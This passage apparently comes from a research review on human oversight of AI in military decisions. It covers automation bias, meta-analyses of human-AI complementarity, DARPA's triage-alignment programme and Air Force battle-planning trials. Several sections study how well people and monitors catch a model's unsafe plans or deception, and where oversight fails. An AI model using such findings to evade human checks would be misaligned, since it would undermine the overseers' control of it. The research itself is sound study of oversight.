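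The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a sailor overlooks an approaching missile that the software did not flag. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not observe whether participants became less watchful when a system they trusted raised no alarm. The measured rates cover only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice.

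### Trust among senior officers and serving personnel

The people who will decide how the US military uses AI are generally much older than cadets. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged 36 to 55. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in the technology in each version.

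On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more for intelligence collection than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower in the scenarios with the most deaths than in those with the fewest.

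Lushenko had also expected officers to trust AI more if America's adversaries used it, but found no such effect. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no difference either. The results suggest that these officers care about a system's performance and the controls on its use, much as the cadets responded to evidence of testing. The results do not support the idea that military training makes people defer to any machine their superiors provide.

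But the survey measured stated trust, and the officers had no recommendation to accept or reject. A person can sincerely prefer precise systems under human control and still approve a wrong target. The descriptions also gave the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, which an officer deciding whether to strike could at best estimate. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His article applies the results to strategic decisions, but the scenario concerned a technology used by forces in the field. His summary for West Point's Modern War Institute describes the subject as partnership with AI on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better.

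*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to targeting by replicating the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and testing the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

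This study's sample was more than eight times as large as the cadet study's, and its interface imitated a real one, so in those respects it is stronger evidence about military users. The greater reluctance when civilians were at risk fits Lushenko's results. Whether that reluctance was a fault depends on how accurate the recommendations were, because caution about a doubtful strike is good judgement. Explanations improve decisions only if they help people reject bad recommendations as well as accept good ones. Even a close replica cannot reproduce months of routine use, during which people may become less careful.

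In an experiment published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers observed how participants behaved in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, whereas earlier surveys had only asked people what they would do. The findings raised the possibility that people sometimes ignore an AI tool's data entirely, although most researchers assume that they at least consider it. If so, some participants who appear to resist wrong advice may never have considered the tool's data, and a low rate of automation bias among participants would be poor evidence that they can recognise the tool's mistakes.

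## Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

The advice in the cadet experiment was right only half the time, so the results could not show how much a good system improves a person's decisions. Many other experiments, mostly on civilian tasks, have used AI systems whose advice was good enough to be useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

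Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They then compared the joint result with the better of the other two. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The researchers who ran that experiment also used the same interface and an equally accurate AI to classify pictures of birds. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone.

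Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Human-AI pairs did worse than their better member, with an average g of −0.23 across 370 effect sizes, which is conventionally a small effect. They did better than people alone, with an average of +0.64, which is medium to large. The second figure may be too high, because studies that found a benefit over people alone appear to have been more likely to be published.

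The more useful comparison depends on whether the AI could do the job by itself. If the law or a commander's orders require a person to approve every strike, it cannot, and the team's gain over an unaided person is the more useful figure. Comparing the team with the better partner then shows how much average accuracy is lost by requiring a person's approval.

### Decisions, creative work and the stronger partner

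The average conceals large differences between types of experiment:

| Experiments | Pair compared with its better member (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

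In a decision task, people choose from fixed options, as when a crew labels a radar contact hostile or not. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Drafting a course of action is closer to a creation task. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

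Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made a bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is probably that the person had the final say in over 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can match the benchmark by ignoring the AI's advice, and any good advice they accept improves on that. A weaker person has to accept nearly all of the AI's advice to match the benchmark, and each mistaken override lowers the pair's performance.

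These results may not apply to the armed forces. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all used older and narrower AI than current language models. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular system.

Most of the experiments also used a single measure, such as overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including a person who makes average performance slightly worse but prevents rare and very serious errors.

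### What has changed with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). It is unclear whether the shortfall has grown since the first review, because the two reviews' confidence intervals overlap and the figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

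Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Most research on these tools therefore cannot show whether the person improved on the AI, and the few experiments that can may be unusual. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this review. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability.

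In a 2024 medical trial, access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did much better than they did. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Although the average study does not find that a person and an AI together beat the better of the two, some studies do. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with recommendations from both a conventional optimisation algorithm and a language model scored 0.534. The better of the two alternatives, a person with only the algorithm or the language model with only the algorithm, scored 0.484. This gain of about 10% shows that complementarity is possible with current systems.

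### Different mistakes, and knowing which is which

A person and an AI together can beat the better of the two only if they make mistakes on different cases and can tell which of them is right in each case.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both conditions separately. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Comparing these answers with those of Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, gives four groups:

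| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Somebody who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%, so the potential gain over Sonnet alone was 12.7 points. Shi and colleagues then had software choose between the answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even with the best-performing rule for each of 260 set-ups, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The people and the AI made different mistakes, but no rule reliably identified which of them was wrong.

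Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make errors, so the potential is often smaller than this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini against people who were 19 percentage points less accurate. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Combining their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

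People may still be a better check on an AI than a second AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. This fits an earlier theoretical model in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), which gives conditions under which a person and an AI outperform several people or several AIs. However, the raters in Shi and colleagues' study were members of the public, and specialists might catch more mistakes, or different ones.

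### Explanations, confidence scores and answering first

Designers have tried to help people recognise an AI's mistakes by changing what people see and when. An explanation is meant to let a person check the reasoning behind a recommendation. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working without AI. Explanations can produce such gains without helping anyone catch an error, by persuading people to accept good advice.

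An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit comes from persuasion. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The answers and explanations therefore did little to help people catch the model's errors. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The experiment does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of seeing two answers.

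Confidence scores are meant to direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. Shi and colleagues tested an interface in which Gemini split a question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and showed its confidence beside them. People could edit these answers and had to supply the missing ones. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. The pre-filled answers may have done more harm than the confidence scores, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

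To be useful, a confidence score must also be lower when the AI is wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. For GPT-5-mini on questions about deception, the figure was about 50%, which is no better than chance. An officer who checked only the low-confidence answers from such a system would find errors about as often as by checking answers at random. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of showing confidence.

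Asking people for their own answer first prevents the AI's answer from shaping it. The cadets answered in this order, but no comparison group saw the advice first. Shi and colleagues' data give an indirect comparison. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people who worked unaided were right 36.7% of the time, while people who first saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time, even though the interface listed the suggestions in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove the assistance caused the drop. It also does not show how accurate the unaided group would be if they then saw Sonnet's answer and could change their own, as the cadets could, because some would correct a mistake and others would abandon a right answer.

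Deliberate friction goes further by making it slower or harder to accept the AI's advice. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in a 2021 paper, cited by Xu and colleagues, that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Two experiments at the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, are also relevant because one took away people's time to check the AI and the other gave them a reason to check it.

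### The Wharton experiments on a wrong assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

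In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves.

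The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Trusting the chatbot was reasonable at first, since participants could not know that its instructions made it fail so often.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as participants without the limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%) and followed correct advice less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), although the time limit's effects on following wrong and correct advice did not differ significantly. In an analysis that pooled all the experiments, time pressure lowered the share of wrong advice that people successfully corrected to 6.2%, a drop of about 12 percentage points. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in failed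 corrections, in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than it increased their willingness to agree with the chatbot.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half of it. They also followed more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

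Shaw and Nave did not set out to compare the pair with its better member, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The chatbot was right about half the time by design:

| Condition | Puzzles solved without the chatbot | Puzzles solved with access to it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| No time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
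| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

People with the chatbot did not clearly beat the better of the two working alone in any condition. Under time pressure, they were about 11 points less accurate than the chatbot's own answers, partly because running out of time counted as a mistake. With payment and feedback, people did as well without the chatbot as with it, so their better checking only offset the harm from its wrong answers. In the second and third experiments, the figures for people without the chatbot are less certain because they come from a single puzzle per person.

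A real military system would be right far more often, so following it would bring more benefit. Its mistakes might be easier to catch than wrong answers chosen to tempt people, or harder if the crew had no other information. The participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel, and none had years of training in the task. The finding about time still matters for a crew with a minute to decide, because it suggests that urgency can make oversight ineffective even if it does not make people more trusting.

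### A seamless interface or one that makes the user stop

A seamless interface lets the user approve the AI's recommendation in as few steps as possible. The best argument for it is that human intervention tends to do more harm as the AI gets stronger. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the results worse when the AI outperformed them, and an interface that encourages doubt is likely to lead users to override some correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Against a fast missile, the delay from questioning a recommendation can be fatal. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

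Constant checking is also tiring. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops studied how people experienced the work, so they do not show which approach caught more errors. However, an overseer who finds the checks pointless may eventually stop doing them properly.

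The case for friction is that people often do not notice when they need to check. In the first Wharton experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who already feel sure have little reason to open an optional panel of evidence. Errors on dangerous cases also matter more than average accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues' raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI assistance. They became better at recognising safe plans, which would look like progress on a measure of overall accuracy.

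Neither argument justifies using the same interface for every decision. Friction is most useful where the AI is likely to be wrong and the officer has independent information, such as a second sensor or an airline timetable. It does the most harm where the AI is reliably better and the decision must be made within seconds. A system that slows down only the doubtful cases needs a rule for identifying them, and a rule based on confidence scores as weak as those in the language-model studies would often select the wrong ones.

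Some of the friction could instead go into training. Crews in combat rarely find out straight away whether a recommendation was right, but a simulator can show them after every decision, and instructors can insert wrong recommendations. The third Wharton experiment suggests that such feedback, at least together with a reward, makes people more selective. But its participants answered only seven puzzles, so it cannot show whether the habit would last through months of work with a system that is almost always right.

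## Delegating battlefield triage: DARPA's In the Moment programme

Nearly all the experiments described so far used questions with known correct answers, such as whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, or whether a hotel review was real or fake. Some military decisions have no correct answer to check against, so nobody can measure how often a person or an AI gets them right. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set up In the Moment to study when people would hand such decisions to an algorithm. Its main test case is triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone at once.

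### Why trained people disagree

When it announced the programme, DARPA (2022) pointed out that two seasoned leaders in the same situation may make different tactical decisions. Two medics may likewise disagree about whether to spend an hour on one soldier with severe wounds, who may die anyway, or on three soldiers with moderate wounds. Better estimates of who would survive might narrow their disagreement but would not end it.

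*Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* describes a study of a pandemic triage tool in which nearly 30% of triage officers lacked confidence in their decisions and about 55% of cases needed arbitration. Physicians interviewed for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* said that triage allows no gold standard for the individual patient. Many of them cited the principle of the greatest good for the greatest number, but that principle does not specify whether "good" means lives saved or healthy years afterwards.

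DARPA wants algorithms that can make triage decisions with the human "off the loop", as Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. Off the loop means nobody approves a decision beforehand or watches the system carry it out. The medic's only oversight is then to decide in advance which algorithm to use and for what.

DARPA (2023) originally planned to start with small units in remote places and move on to mass-casualty events. Separate contractors would measure how people decide, build the algorithms and run the evaluation. Kitware, one of the companies that build the algorithms, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025 and also covered cybersecurity.

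### Measuring how a medic decides

The programme describes each person by a few decision-making attributes, stable tendencies that show up in hard choices. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on two. A medic who scores high on "volume of life" tries to save as many people as possible, and one who scores high on "quality of life" favours casualties likely to recover well.

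Participants filled in psychological questionnaires and answered probes, which are short scenarios that force a choice. One probe showed two casualties and offered five courses of action. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used fewer. They used a standard statistical technique to turn each person's scores into a smooth probability distribution, which can represent a medic who usually tries to save the most people but sometimes chooses otherwise.

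They then compared the medic's distribution, *P*, with the AI's, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*)

Here *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D*(*P*‖*M*), the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) over all possible choices, measures how far *P* departs from that average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In an invented example, a medic saves the larger group in 80% of probes. An AI that does so in 60% has a divergence of about 0.035 from the medic, while one that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

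The measure compares overall tendencies and ignores individual cases. If the medic and the AI each save the larger group in eight probes out of ten, the divergence is zero, but they could disagree on four of the ten. A good match therefore does not guarantee that the AI would treat a particular casualty as the medic would.

### Tuning a language model to match

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether instructions alone could change a model's priorities. They used 62 triage scenarios. Each choice in a scenario reflected a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert (the tendency to favour patients who seem more deserving). The instructions defined the attribute and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves.

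Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, Hu and colleagues combined answers from repeated runs. To get a high-fairness decision, they ran the model five times with instructions to favour high fairness and five times with instructions to favour low fairness. Each answer from the first set added one point to the chosen option's score, and each answer from the second set subtracted one. If option A was chosen three times in the first set and once in the second, and option B twice in the first and four times in the second, A would score 2 and B would score −2, so A would be selected.

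The table shows how often each model picked the choice that matched the target, first for high targets and then for low ones:

| Model | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% / 45% | 69% / 55% | 75% / 75% |
| Falcon 7B | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |

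The method worked well for three models and failed for Falcon. But the scenario writers deliberately made the link between choices and attributes obvious, so a high score shows that a model can follow a stated priority, not that it decides as a real medic would. The models are also small and old by current standards, and one attribute had only three scenarios.

*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the same kind of tuning. In one scenario, a thief and a person who had tried to stop him were both injured. The untuned model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. After tuning for high moral desert, it chose the other person first and gave that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

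Kitware later changed its system so that the language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, instead of choosing an option directly. The system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target profile. A reviewer can see from the ratings why an option was chosen, although the ratings themselves may be wrong.

### Whether medical staff delegate to a matched AI

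In Cohn and colleagues' first full test of the idea, 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, rated decision-makers without knowing whether they were human or AI. How closely a decision-maker matched a participant on either attribute did not significantly predict that participant's trust in it.

The researchers then revised the scenarios, displayed a standard estimate of each injury's severity, and repeated the test. This time, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but not for quality of life. Because the quality-of-life results were weak, they developed a new scoring method and applied it to the same data. The relationship then appeared for both attributes, but this result needs confirmation from new participants.

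Smith and colleagues ran a larger pilot study with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant had made in a similar scenario, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The researchers also varied whether participants saw explanations, but this had no statistically clear effect. They conclude that explanations helped most when people agreed with the AI, but in their regression, leaving out the explanation lowered trust more among people who disagreed, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

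The strongest results from military medical staff are in undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, which have not been through peer review. The team recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from an Air National Guard unit and an Army division, and reported results for 64. It measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a patient's responsibility for the situation affects priority;
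- affiliation focus, or favouring patients from one's own unit;
- personal safety, or how far medics put their own safety first;
- search or stay, or whether to look for more casualties or continue with current ones.

Each participant saw decisions from an AI matched to their own profile, a mismatched AI and an untuned one. Participants trusted the AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When forced to choose between the matched and the untuned AI, they still chose the matched one 85% of the time, because even a slight preference decides a forced choice. Kitware gives the same figure, 85%, as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first.

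A forced choice between two AIs cannot show whether a medic would rather keep the decision or give it to a colleague. Cohn and colleagues hid the fact that the decision-maker was an AI, which isolates the effect of shared priorities but leaves out any reluctance to let a machine decide who gets treated. Smith and colleagues cite mixed evidence on that reluctance. In one study, people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions, while in another, people were more willing to delegate to an AI.

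British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, using simulated mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality. They judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a statement from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, gives neither the number of participants nor any results. Kitware's account also gives no results for the cybersecurity work.

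### When there is a right answer

If a case has a right answer, the simple deferral rule is to give it to whichever partner is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this rule into a machine-learning method. Their system learns two functions, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to an expert. The expert may be the better choice because they have information the AI lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who can read a patient's medical records while the AI sees only the X-ray.

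In an invented example, a crew faces two equally common types of radar contact:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 95% right | 75% right |
| Type B | 65% right | 95% right |
| Average | 80% right | 85% right |

The crew is right 95% of the time if the person takes all the type A contacts and the AI takes all the type B ones, although going by the averages alone would mean giving the AI every contact.

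That requires knowing which type each contact is. Suppose the routing is correct with probability *r*, whatever the type. A correctly routed contact goes to a partner who is right 95% of the time. A misrouted one goes to a partner who is right 75% or 65% of the time, an average of 70%. Overall accuracy in per cent is then:

95*r* + 70(1 − *r*) = 70 + 25*r*

This exceeds the AI's 85% only if *r* is above 60%. Routing the contacts by coin toss would give 82.5%, better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Sending a type B contact to the person lowers the chance of a right answer by 30 points, compared with 20 points for sending a type A contact to the AI, so the crew should use the AI when in doubt.

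Real routing methods often do no better than a single decision-maker working alone. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) used a standard dataset to compare several learned methods for passing cases from a classifier to other models. Perfect routing among those other models would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points over the best of them. Only one method improved on the classifier alone, and the rest did worse. The experts in this test were models, and people may be harder to predict because their performance changes as they tire and learn. Poor routing also helps explain why human-AI pairs on average perform worse than their better member alone.

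Triage decisions as a whole cannot follow this rule, because nobody can say who is right about whether three moderate injuries outweigh one severe one. But they involve questions of fact, such as whether a casualty is bleeding internally or would survive an hour's wait, and researchers can measure how often medics and AI systems answer those correctly.

### Whether willingness justifies delegation

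A medic may willingly delegate to an AI that makes bad decisions. Salehi and colleagues (2024) had 177 subject-matter experts use AI decision-support tools and rate them on a trustworthiness checklist. The ratings correlated closely with the experts' trust in the tools, but Salehi and colleagues warn that higher ratings may not lead to better performance by the human and AI together. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical AI should move beyond measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance.

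Matching an AI to its user makes this problem worse in one respect, because people tend to approve of choices they would have made themselves, including bad ones. A medic who favours his own unit may well prefer an AI that does the same. Favouring one's own unit can be unlawful, since the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers on both sides, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Dstl describes the affiliation question as one about patients with comparable injuries, which reduces the conflict with the Convention, but in the *ALIGN* scenario the more seriously injured person had to wait.

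An AI matched to a medic is also a poor check on that medic, because it is designed to copy the medic's priorities and will share any fault in them. The second Patriot battery was a similarly poor check on the first in 2003.

DARPA says it wants AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", so willingness is only part of the aim. The programme also has advisers on ethics and law. McVay and colleagues present matching as an addition to competence. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, specifies that the algorithms should share the attributes of *trusted* humans, which would exclude a medic with a record of poor judgement. But in their trust test, McVay and colleagues matched the AI to the participants themselves, so the results show that people trust an AI that resembles them, not that those people deserved to be trusted.

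Supporters can also argue that no AI is neutral. Even the untuned model in the thief scenario prioritised severity of injury, though its user had not chosen that priority. This is a good reason to measure and disclose an AI's priorities, but a weaker reason to match them to each user. A military medical service could instead settle on one lawful set of priorities and tune every system to it.

Shared priorities are not enough to justify delegating to an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation must balance an AI's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. An AI that prioritises saving the most lives, as a medic does, will still let people die if it misjudges who can survive. Cohn and colleagues' final study largely removed this risk by showing participants a severity estimate for each casualty, but in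 the field the AI would have to work from incomplete or faulty readings.

Neither Cohn and colleagues nor McVay and colleagues report a direct test, in which medics would choose whether to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities but gets some of the medical facts wrong. The result would matter more for triage than for most decision support, because once a medic has delegated to an off-the-loop system, nobody is left to notice its mistakes before they affect a patient.

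## The US Air Force's battle-planning experiments, 2025 to 2026

Planning an air strike involves choices as contestable as those in triage, such as how much danger to aircrew a target justifies. But some parts of a plan are right or wrong regardless of the commander's priorities. For example, a bomber must have enough fuel to reach its target. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the best-known result, 97% of one tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

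### How a sprint works

Most participants are air battle managers, who follow the air picture on a screen and direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them at an unclassified office in Las Vegas, along with programmers from several companies and the squadron's own programming team. Over about two weeks, the programmers watch the battle managers work, then write software for them and revise it as the battle managers try it in simulated combat. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous.

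The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint in 2025 dealt with one of them. Even choosing a weapon can be complicated. Captain Steven Mohan, a participating battle manager, told DefenseScoop that one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link. A full course of action adds refuelling, jamming, timing and where everyone goes afterwards.

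| Experiment | Task for the software | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible, permitted and desirable actions | Crews with the tools decided seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Tools answered in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options as people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's |
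| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | One captain reported five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Position and sustain forces, according to the solicitation | No figures for speed or workable plans |

Henley (2025) explained in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that American and Canadian battle managers in DASH 1 first worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with the new tools. Deb Henley is a public affairs writer for the squadron's parent wing, so her articles are the organisers' own account. The AI run came second, when the participants had already had some practice. A crew that repeated the exercise without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

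For the course-of-action sprint, the Air Force asked in its request for proposals (listed on the procurement site BidNet Direct) how many decision opportunities the human-machine team recognised or missed, how fast and error-free its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in them. These are good questions about joint performance, but the published DASH 3 results mostly describe the software.

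### What the 97% and 48% compare

Henley gives both percentages in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97% refers to recommendations from the best tool, and the 48% to courses of action that people produced in around 19 minutes. Neither figure covers plans that people chose or edited with AI help.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a starting point. A crew that finishes such a plan may correct its faults or add new ones. Since human-AI pairs in civilian experiments did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, the Air Force cannot assume that its crews would preserve the tool's 97%.

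The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' software against typical human performance. The highest score in a group is usually partly luck, and Henley gives neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans behind the percentages. If seven equally good tools each produced workable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. The Air Force has a sound reason to care about the best tool, because it would buy that one, but it would need to test the winner again on new problems.

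Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as space or the sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants worked with unclassified imitations of their usual systems, and the organisers put them under time pressure to create realistic stress.

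However, the AI tools had no military background either, as Breaking Defense pointed out. According to Ohlund, people and software received the same briefing material of about 20 pages, including the commander's guidance and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People, unlike the best tools, forgot some of it under pressure. But the company with the 97% score had prepared the material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The tool's answer time does not include that work, which somebody would have to repeat when the data changed.

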